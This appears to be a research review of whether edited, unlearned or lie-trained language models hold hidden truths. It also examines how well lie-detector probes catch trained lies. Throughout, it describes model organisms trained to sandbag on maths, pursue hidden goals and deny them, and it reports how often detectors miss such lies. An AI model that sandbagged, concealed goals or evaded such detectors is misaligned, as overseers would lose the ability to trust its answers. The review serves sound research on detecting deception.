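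The result most relevant to planted falsehoods comes from training on incorrect answers. For each question, the researchers trained the model on statements made from all the wrong options. This lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, and retraining on other facts brought accuracy back close to its original level. So training a model on false statements about a fact does not necessarily remove the true one. But these statements contradicted one another, whereas SDF trains the model on thousands of documents that agree on a single false account. To test SDF in the same way, researchers could implant many unrelated falsehoods, correct some of them by further training, and see whether the original truths returned for the rest.

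The argument depends on the facts being independent. A model that has lost the year of an event might still infer the right decade from what it knows about the people involved. To rule out such inferences, Deeb and Roger also used randomly generated names and birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning may look more robust on facts learned this way than on facts from the original training. The facts that best rule out guessing are therefore probably also easier to remove. For the same reason, benchmarks built on invented authors, including the one behind the Unlearning Depth Score, may overstate how well unlearning works on real knowledge.

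Retraining can show that a truth is recoverable, but not that it was present in the activations beforehand. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes find little of the targeted knowledge after unlearning with RMU, even though other methods can bring it back.

If retraining fails to recover the original truth, the result is even harder to interpret. Some methods are designed to make further training slow or difficult, so they could block recovery without removing any knowledge. A badly damaged model may also fail to relearn, like the one Xu and colleagues unlearned at the higher learning rate.

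## Do lie detectors work on models trained to say false things?

Lie detectors catch most of the lies that a prompt instructs models to tell, but far fewer of the lies that models are trained to tell. Newer probes have narrowed the gap, but one of the best still missed about 60 percent of the lies in a typical model trained to lie when it was set to flag at most 2 percent of honest answers. There seem to be no published tests of lie detectors on models changed by ROME, MEMIT or SDF, so the evidence comes from models trained to lie in other ways.

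### What a lie detector should flag

A truth probe scores a sentence regardless of who produced it, while a lie detector scores an answer as the model gives it and should flag the answer if the model believes it is false. Whether the answer is actually false doesn't matter. For example, a model that is wrong about the year of a battle would still be lying if it contradicted its own belief and happened to give the correct year.

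When an edited model says that Curie discovered krypton, the detector should flag the answer if the edit suppressed the original fact and the model still represents radium as the true answer. It should not flag the answer if the edit replaced the fact, or if only a specially trained prefix can make the model answer "radium".

That last verdict depends on the definition of a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context. They note that some earlier work counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, which would classify many more edited answers as lies.

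A model can also say false things by reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. This model is probably producing a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. It might even have learned to treat the correct answer as depending on the user's name. A ROME edit, which makes one word likely after one name, looks more like this reflex than like a plan to mislead.

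### Four detectors on 31 prompted models

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the answer and the written reasoning that led to it, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- **The Apollo probe** is a classifier on the activations over the answer. It learns from factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.
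- **The Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". It learns from honest answers, lies that the model then confesses to, and lies that it denies.
- **The Unrelated Questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. It looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" each time.

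The researchers set thresholds for the probes and the classifier that flagged 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions. They then tested all four detectors on trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also told the model to stand by its lie.

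Across 31 open-weight models, with two billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors did better on more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71). Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning. On Llama, the Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier both scored 0.84. Most studies of editing and unlearning use models without written reasoning, so a judge would have little to read.

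### Thirteen models with a hidden belief

A model organism is a model trained to have some property so that researchers can test detection methods on it. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them, using two versions of a Qwen reasoning model with 27 billion weights. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. One kind answers as if the user were a woman. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English.

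To make each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, including its written reasoning. After another model made small corrections, the researchers fine-tuned on the responses without the system prompt. For the lie-detection tests, they kept only answers whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, as when a model writes that it knows the user is female and then denies knowing.

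They also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. The gender models based on the older Qwen version used their trained assumption in 60 percent of such cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78 percent. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new questions. This is better evidence of a belief than a memorised denial, although not every task required the assumption.

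On these organisms, detection was much worse than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the failure comes from where the thresholds were set. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the Apollo probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four, but hardly any lies scored high enough to reach the threshold. Choosing a better threshold in advance is difficult. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration discrepancy in the original Apollo work, the share of lies caught on one dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

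The type of lie also matters. The researchers put the gender instructions in the system prompt of a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie, and it told the same lies. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier scored only 0.50 and 0.51, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The first two detectors therefore fail on this behaviour whether or not the model was trained to lie, and only the Did-You-Lie probe's decline is evidence that training had an effect.

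The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers selected lies whose written reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. They would have left out a model that lied without writing down its belief. ROME and SDF don't train a model to write about a hidden truth, so the score is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on models altered by either method.

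### Proving a hidden belief is itself lie detection

Cooney and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier families of open-weight model organisms and concluded that many of the models presented as liars may not have believed the opposite of what they said. For three families, the original researchers had checked only behaviour. The researchers who trained one set of models to underperform on tests wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". There was more evidence for three other families, but a learned link between inputs and outputs could still explain it. The strongest case was a model trained to assume the user's gender, but the version trained to assume the user was a woman assumed a man in 23 percent of new tasks.

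Asking the models doesn't settle the matter either. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these organisms, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20 percent of relevant questions before being trained to have them. The two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. If a detector fails on an organism built from Llama, the detector may be weak, or the model may have had no contrary belief.

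To label an answer as a lie, researchers must show that the model represents a different answer as true, and showing this is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can identify, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

Researchers can confirm that an edited model knew about radium before the edit, but this doesn't show that it still does. Cooney and colleagues list the assumption that a model retains widely known facts from its original training as one possible source of evidence, but for an edited fact, that assumption is in doubt. If researchers used a truth probe to label "krypton" as a lie and a lie detector then flagged it, this would show only that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

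A model's beliefs can also change with the context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that when Google's Gemini was told it was Qwen, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The paper suggests that the plain statement had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, it was not lying when it denied being Gemini, even though it contradicted what it said elsewhere.

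### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The benchmark treats a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers.

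In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions they have shown they can answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A judge reading the transcript did best on the benchmark overall but could not detect these lies, because a false "I do not know the answer" looks the same as a true one.

To find out whether a model knows an answer it denies knowing, Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, so the dataset resembles the situation of an unlearned model trained to say "I don't know". They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials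 on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

The tests had to control for the wording of the replies. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. Several directions built from honest and deceptive role-play mostly detected the same wording.

Researchers could compute such a direction for an unlearned model from facts it was meant to keep, then apply it to questions about the forget set. A high score would suggest that the model still treats the question as one it can answer. It wouldn't prove that the answer remains, since a model can keep a signal of familiarity after losing the content, as may have happened in Rupa and Andy's work on memorised texts.

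### Role-play and the default belief

Role-play makes it harder to say whose belief a detector should track. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use what they call the default belief, the position the ordinary assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt and dropped questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. They count any answer that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even when it fits a persona the model is playing.

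They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true responses from the false ones well. But a probe could do this by detecting the system prompt alone, because every false response followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of response after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning the probe tended to rate the persona's falsehoods as more honest than the truth.

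Three further tests checked what the probes had learned to detect instead of truth. In one, the system prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the model answers 7 + 6 with either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, apparently because they give higher honesty scores to responses that follow instructions. The exception scored below chance on the original persona responses. Some probes also responded to how likely an answer was, or to whether it matched the persona's beliefs.

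The researchers then trained a probe on true and false statements, negated statements, and questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.980 on the original responses, 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three further tests. They had designed the training data to handle those three tests, so the persona scores are more impressive. But this is essentially a truth probe applied to the model's own answers. Every default belief in the dataset was also correct, so the results can't show whether the probe tracks what the model believes or what is true.

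Default belief doesn't help much in identifying lies about edited facts. If researchers ask a successfully edited model five times what Curie discovered, it answers "krypton" each time, so krypton is its default belief and the answer can't be a lie by this definition. They could use the unedited model's default belief instead, but they would have to assume that the edit left that belief in place.

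### Stronger results from broader training

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better detection. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. In their account, a model believes a statement in a given context if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a search.
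2. Something in the context pushes the model to deny the statement, and the model asserts it once that pressure is removed.
3. The model did well on training data that it could only have predicted well by taking the statement to be true.

They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, mostly ones where the text or common knowledge shows whether the final answer is a knowing falsehood. Their largest probe, axial, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. To test an answer, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

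They applied the probe to seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues and to one of their own. Each organism denied its own hidden goal, which was a lie, and denied goals it didn't have, which was honest. With the written reasoning removed, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the mathematics model.

However, the probe may not have found anything that the model's output doesn't also reveal. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "No" or "Yes" to the same follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. This simpler method is worth trying first when testing an edited model.

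Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism themselves. Its goal is to steer customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but it has this goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials at a threshold that flagged at most 2 percent of honest ones. With free customers, it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this correct, because the model might then be said to believe that it has no such goal.

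Their explanation for the mathematics model is less convincing. They argue that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no mathematics. When they had it answer a mathematics question first, the AUROC for its later denial rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A second method for reading activations also performed worst on this model, which supports their view. But the earlier answer puts an example of the hidden behaviour in the context, so the denial now contradicts the context, which is what the probe had learned to spot. And if researchers take a missed lie as a sign that the model wasn't lying, missed lies can no longer count as evidence against the detector.

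They also tested false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China, a natural example of training that produces falsehoods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that three such models scored below 30 percent for honesty and that simple techniques brought out many more truthful answers, so the models had evidently retained much of the information they denied. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six models. However, the test used only the clearest cases, leaving out 81 to 92 percent of the answers. Each model's truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probes could have partly relied on differences between topics.

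### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated Cooney and colleagues' comparison between lies and honest answers to control questions. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. When they trained simple probes on single layers with the new data, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Combining layers and tokens therefore explains between just under half and all of the improvement. The comparison is inexact because Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. The axial probe also had the written reasoning in its context, where the model had already stated what it was about to deny.

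The gap between the two papers' results looks larger than it is because they emphasise different measures. Cooney and colleagues emphasise accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, which needs no threshold. With its threshold set to flag at most 2 percent of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40 percent of lies, from 5 percent for the mathematics model to 94 percent for Bird Labs.

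The studies also disagree about which answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector accepts a flat-earther persona's claims, because the ordinary assistant would reject them. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow that a persona may have beliefs of its own, so they can count it as a success when a detector doesn't flag such claims.

Their criteria still don't settle what an edited model believes. A ROME edit changes the weights, so the prompt contains no pressure that could be removed. The original training may show that the model once believed in radium, but not that the belief survived. After SDF, the model could even count as believing both the truth and the falsehood under the third condition, if it needed to accept the false claim to predict the new documents well.

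### How much does a missing flag tell us?

Suppose that a model gives a false answer and a lie detector doesn't flag it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model was lying anyway:

P(lie | no flag) = p(1 − T) / [p(1 − T) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

where p is the chance of a lie before the test, T is the share of lies that the detector flags and F is the share of honest answers that it flags. As an assumption, let p be 50 percent, with "sincerely mistaken" as the only alternative.

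For the Did-You-Lie probe on trained organisms, the median balanced accuracy is 0.65, so T + (1 − F) = 1.30. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. If the same rate holds for honest answers in their test, F = 0.01 and T = 1.30 − 0.99 = 0.31. When the probe does not flag an answer, the chance that it is a lie then falls from 50 percent to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.99), or 41 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The rates for the axial probe are measured, except that F is rounded up to its limit of 2 percent.

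| Detector and type of lie | Lies flagged (T) | Honest answers flagged (F) | Chance of a lie after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie, prompted | 63%, derived | 1%, assumed | 27% |
| Did-You-Lie, trained | 31%, derived | 1%, assumed | 41% |
| Apollo, trained | 5%, derived | 1%, assumed | 49% |
| Axial, median organism | 40% | 2% | 38% |
| Axial, mathematics model | 5% | 2% | 49% |
| Axial, Bird Labs | 94% | 2% | 6% |

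The assumption that the Did-You-Lie probe flags 1 percent of honest answers matters little when an answer isn't flagged. If the probe flagged 20 percent of honest answers instead, the same balanced accuracy would give T = 0.50, and the chance that an unflagged answer is a lie would fall from 41 to 38 percent. The assumption matters more for flagged answers, where the chance of a lie would fall from 97 to 71 percent.

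Cooney and colleagues hope that detectors will one day support claims such as "this model does not have this belief" with at least 95 percent confidence. With even prior odds and F at 1 percent, a detector would have to catch about 95 percent of lies for the absence of a flag to justify that confidence. Asking more questions helps less than the formula implies, because a probe that misses one lie from the mathematics model will probably miss the next.

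An edited model may also produce "krypton" by reflex, without lying or being sincerely mistaken. A good detector shouldn't flag a reflex or a sincere mistake, so the absence of a flag doesn't show which of the two occurred.

### What a test on edited models would need

There are no known lie-detector results for unlearned models either, though this is less certain than for ROME and SDF. The closest evidence comes from truth probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares two kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of historical figures raised the scores of those figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, raised the scores of some false claims about historical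 atrocities by 0.28. A working lie detector should flag false answers more often after the historical-figure training, which barely changed the model's representation of the truth.

ROME poses a particular problem because it makes the new answer extremely likely. Some of the detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested rely partly on likelihood, so they could pass "krypton" as honest just because it is likely. Researchers could check this by using ROME to install true facts that the model didn't know. They should also instruct the edited model to lie about unedited facts. If the detector misses those lies, its failure to flag "krypton" is uninformative.

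Al Zami and colleagues use another control that would also work well for edited models. They run the fine-tuned model's answers through the original model and apply the detector to those activations too. If the detector separates the lies equally well there, it may be responding only to the text. Edited facts need this control because an unedited model's activations can mark "Curie discovered krypton" as false whatever the edited model represents as true.

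## Is an edited model lying, mistaken or neither?

A model that has absorbed a plausible falsehood from synthetic documents is best described as mistaken, while a model that reasons about a secret and then denies it is lying. The answer "Krypton" after a ROME edit fits neither description well. It is closer to a trained reflex, because the evidence doesn't show that the model believes either answer. These judgments depend on what counts as a lie and what it takes for a model to believe something, and philosophers disagree about both.

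### What counts as a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the four conditions of the traditional definition of lying. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who believes a falsehood and passes it on has made an honest mistake.

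An edited model can fail several of these conditions. GPT-2 XL only continues a text, so it isn't addressing anyone when it completes "Marie Curie discovered". To intend to deceive, a model would have to represent what its user believes and aim to change it. One sign of this aim would be that the model changes its answer when the user plainly can't be fooled. ROME makes "krypton" likely after Curie's name regardless of who is asking, so the answer alone isn't evidence of an intent to deceive.

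Many philosophers reject the fourth condition. One of their examples is a witness who fears a violent defendant and gives false testimony that nobody in court will believe. The witness seems to be lying without trying to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues also leave out the intention to deceive, though they acknowledge that everyday usage typically includes it. Their definition is easier to apply to models because it leaves belief as the main thing to establish.

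Definitions of lying that don't require an intention to deceive differ over speakers who have no belief about whether their statement is true. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". By this definition, a model with no view about Curie that states "krypton" without hedging is lying, provided that its output counts as an assertion. Thomas Carson's definition requires the speaker to guarantee that the statement is true. Whether a model can guarantee anything is about as hard to settle as whether it can intend anything, although users do rely on what chat models tell them. Lie-detection researchers commonly require that the speaker believe the statement is false, a narrower definition that avoids counting every unsupported guess as a lie.

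"I don't know" is a special case because it is a statement about the model itself. It is a lie only if the model represents itself as knowing the answer, and a model can store the answer without doing that. A model that changes the subject isn't lying on the traditional definition, even if it knows the answer, because lying requires making a statement and the model is only withholding one.

### Three accounts of belief

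On the most common account, a belief is a representation in the mind that guides what someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that the representation must be ready for use in reasoning and decisions, not just stored. People have many standing beliefs that they aren't thinking about but can call on when a question comes up.

By this standard, a trace of a fact about radium in the weights is not a belief unless the model can use it in its ordinary processing. Psychologists have observed something similar in people. Someone who has forgotten a list of word pairs, such as "bird" and "truck", may find them easier to learn the second time, because the first lesson left a trace that the person can't use to answer a question. If an unlearned fact returns quickly under retraining, the model may have kept a trace of this kind.

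The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a second account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, whatever produces it. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. He compares this to extraversion, which is a matter of how someone acts and reacts, not the brain states behind it.

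Schwitzgebel's full account includes conscious experiences. To avoid having to decide whether machines have any, he proposes a substitute called "belief*". A language model believes* a claim if:

- it consistently states the claim when asked directly
- it often states the claim where it is relevant to something else
- it rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it
- it draws obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter to its answer
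- these tendencies stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

A model edited with ROME reliably meets only the first condition, and only for some wordings. Edited models often fail to draw conclusions from the new fact, and many repeat the new answer even after the word "not". They don't believe* the original answer either, because they rarely give it when asked. But after SDF on a plausible claim, a model largely meets all five conditions.

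On Schwitzgebel's account, two models that would behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, even if only one of them still represents radium internally. A probe reading is then only evidence of how a model would behave. Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that mapping internal features onto beliefs is too fragile a method by itself.

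It is hard to decide which situations count. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may never say so, but would if the political climate changed. Perhaps the answer "radium" is hidden in an edited model in the same way. However, changing a speaker's circumstances is different from changing the speaker. If an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention radium brings the answer back, the edited model was already disposed to give it. If researchers first have to delete some of the weights, they have only found a disposition of the altered model. The trained prefix that Baser and colleagues used falls in between, because it leaves the weights unchanged but consists of vectors that no user could type.

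The third account, from Daniel Dennett, ties belief to prediction. We can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from the functions of its parts, or by assuming that it acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in its behaviour that the first two methods miss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a single belief, that a hurricane may be coming, explains why Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions.

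Attributing to an SDF model the belief that cakes bake best at 450°F helps predict what it will do when it writes oven software, drafts safety rules for a bakery and estimates its maintenance costs. A ROME edit is easier to describe as a link between Curie's name and the word "krypton". If that description is right, the model should also say "krypton" after "Marie Curie did not discover", whereas a model that believed she discovered krypton should say some other word.

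### When different questions get different answers

Some people sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they weren't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel calls these "in-between" cases, and argues that it is not quite right to say either that such people have the belief or that they lack it. The model that used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but marked it as false in a critique, looks like another in-between case. Dennett similarly accepts that two incompatible sets of beliefs can fit someone's behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which set the person really has.

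The dispositional account is supposed to handle in-between belief better than the representational account, because a representation seems to be either stored or not. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's version of the dispositional account fails. A representational account can also explain mixed behaviour if a mind has several stores and different questions draw on different ones. Some philosophers compare beliefs to a map, on which moving a mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else. Someone with inconsistent beliefs would need more than one map. An edited model might use one map to solve physics problems and another to look for errors.

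This second idea makes a claim about the model's internals that researchers could test, whereas in-between belief only describes mixed behaviour. If the idea is right, activations copied from a physics problem should carry the inverse cube law, and those copied from a critique should carry the inverse square law. The model could then state the false law in a physics problem without lying, because the store holding the true law would have played no part in the answer. Researchers who count a contrary belief in any context would still call the answer a lie.

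### Can a probe reading count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. These standards could be applied, for example, when a probe on an edited model classifies "Marie Curie discovered radium" as true.

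Accuracy requires the probe to be right about things the model can be expected to know. The probe has to be tested on facts the edit didn't affect, because what the model believes about the edited fact is the question. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and treat detecting false ones as a later step. They add that for a model trained on specially made data, it may be better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given those data. This standard suits SDF, where thousands of documents support the false claim and a reasonable reader with no other information would accept it.

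Coherence requires the probe's classifications to be consistent with one another. If it classes the radium sentence as true, it should class the negation as false, and it should also class as true both "Marie Curie discovered radium and Paris is in France" and "Radium was discovered by Marie Curie". A ROME edit could make the probe fail on the reworded sentence simply because of word order. The edit takes effect at Curie's name, and by then the model has already processed "radium". Classing both the radium and the krypton sentences as true would still be coherent, since one person can discover two elements.

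Uniformity means that the same probe should work across subjects. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe does well on this criterion because they trained it on unrelated questions and applied it unchanged to the implanted claims. A probe that worked on the radium example only after training on other edited facts would do badly. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might represent truth differently for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but a single probe could easily miss them.

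The fourth standard, use, matters most for lying. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a ROME edit. Use is also hard to recognise, because a deceiver and an honest speaker rely equally on true beliefs but behave differently.

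Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes on language models against all four standards. In large models, the probes were accurate, and steering activations along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, and a narrow edit is probably more likely to disturb it than the other standards. If a probe gives incoherent readings on an edited model, researchers should check how coherent its readings were before the edit.

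Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require that beliefs stay the same when a model's weights change. Without that requirement, a belief in radium before the edit would be weak evidence that the edited model still holds it.

### What one edited sentence leaves open

Even a rational believer couldn't tell from "Marie Curie discovered krypton" which other beliefs to change. Curie might have discovered radium as well. William Ramsay might have worked with her, or might have taken the credit for her discovery. The answers to further questions depend on which of these histories is true, and the edit doesn't specify one.

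*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists this among 12 open problems. Its example is learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are citizens of a third country. The right conclusion also depends on what else the believer accepts, so an odd answer after an edit may come from an unusual background belief rather than a failure to revise. Edits normally come without a source or any indication of how strong the evidence is. SDF leaves less open because its documents are generated from a description that specifies much of the world in which the claim is true. This may partly explain why models apply SDF claims more widely than directly edited ones.

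To measure how far edited models fall short of rational revision, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where the right answer can be calculated. They started from 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and linked some of them. Where people studied, for example, made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to play the part of a rational agent. For a person's occupation, this agent calculates

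P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

adding up over every school the person might have attended.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a woman went to school A and a 10 percent chance that she went to school B, and that 80 percent of A's graduates but only 10 percent of B's become film producers. The chance that she is a producer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73 percent. If new evidence raises the probability of school B to 95 percent, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 14 percent. How far it falls depends on the strength of the evidence. Hase and colleagues therefore treated each edit as evidence of a fixed strength, either equal to 1,000 observations or just enough to make the new answer 95 percent probable.

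After the transformer was edited by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP layers, it gave the new answer to the edited question practically every time. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a linked question, the transformer got that answer right in only 1 percent of cases. In one example, changing a woman's school should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer didn't make that change.

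This does not clearly show that larger models would reason as badly. The small transformer had not learned what "and" and "not" mean even before the edit. It was also trained on sentences that stated each person's occupation. The rational agent uses such sentences only to learn which occupations go with which schools, then works out a person's occupation from the school alone. A model could reasonably also give some weight to the sentences about that particular person. The experiment shows more clearly how narrow the edit was.

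Hase and colleagues doubt that a small amount of fine-tuning would make any model revise its beliefs rationally. Models learn to predict a fixed collection of text, and that training doesn't reward them for working out what follows when the world changes. However, models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence against Hase and colleagues' view.

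It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. A model trained on the writing of many people may represent what each kind of author would believe without having a view of its own. Training that rewards truthful answers probably pushes it towards a single view, but nobody knows how far.

### Six cases

The table applies the three accounts of belief to six kinds of model. In it, an answer counts as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

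| Case | Belief as a representation that guides behaviour | Belief as a pattern of dispositions | Belief as the best explanation of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME edit | No verdict: radium is often recoverable, but it may play no part in the answer | Reflex: the model says "krypton" but draws few conclusions from it | Reflex: a link between a name and a word predicts the answers best |
| Model trained to say "I don't know" | No verdict: the fact is often still present, but the model may not represent itself as knowing it | Reflex: it professes ignorance when asked but may favour the fact once a reply is under way | Reflex: a learned opening phrase explains the replies |
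| Plausible SDF claim | Mistake: the claim usually passes as true on a truth probe and guides other answers | Mistake: the model applies the claim widely and defends it | Mistake: belief in the claim predicts answers to new questions |
| Egregious SDF claim | No verdict: different tasks may draw on different representations | No verdict: the model uses the claim in some tasks and rejects it in others | No verdict: neither belief predicts all the answers |
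| False claim in the prompt | No verdict: the claim can pass as true on a probe while the weights still hold the truth | No verdict: the model adopts the claim but often drops it when challenged | No verdict: believing and playing along predict the same answers until someone objects |
| Model that reasons about a secret and denies it | Lie: the belief appears in its reasoning and guides other tasks | Lie: it often acts on the belief but denies it when asked | Lie: a belief and a rule to hide it predict both kinds of answer |

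It is safest to call a model mistaken when the claim is about events after its knowledge cutoff, because the model never learned a truth that the claim could contradict. For other plausible claims, the case for calling it mistaken rests more on how models behave when challenged than on the standard probe, because a prompt can also flip the probe's result.

Acceptance, which philosophers distinguish from belief, may be the most useful idea for describing how a model treats a false claim in its prompt. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it is literally true, and a prompted model may similarly accept a claim for the length of a conversation. Nobody is deceived when the model repeats a claim the user wrote, but users may well be deceived if a company put the claim in a system prompt they can't see, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases.

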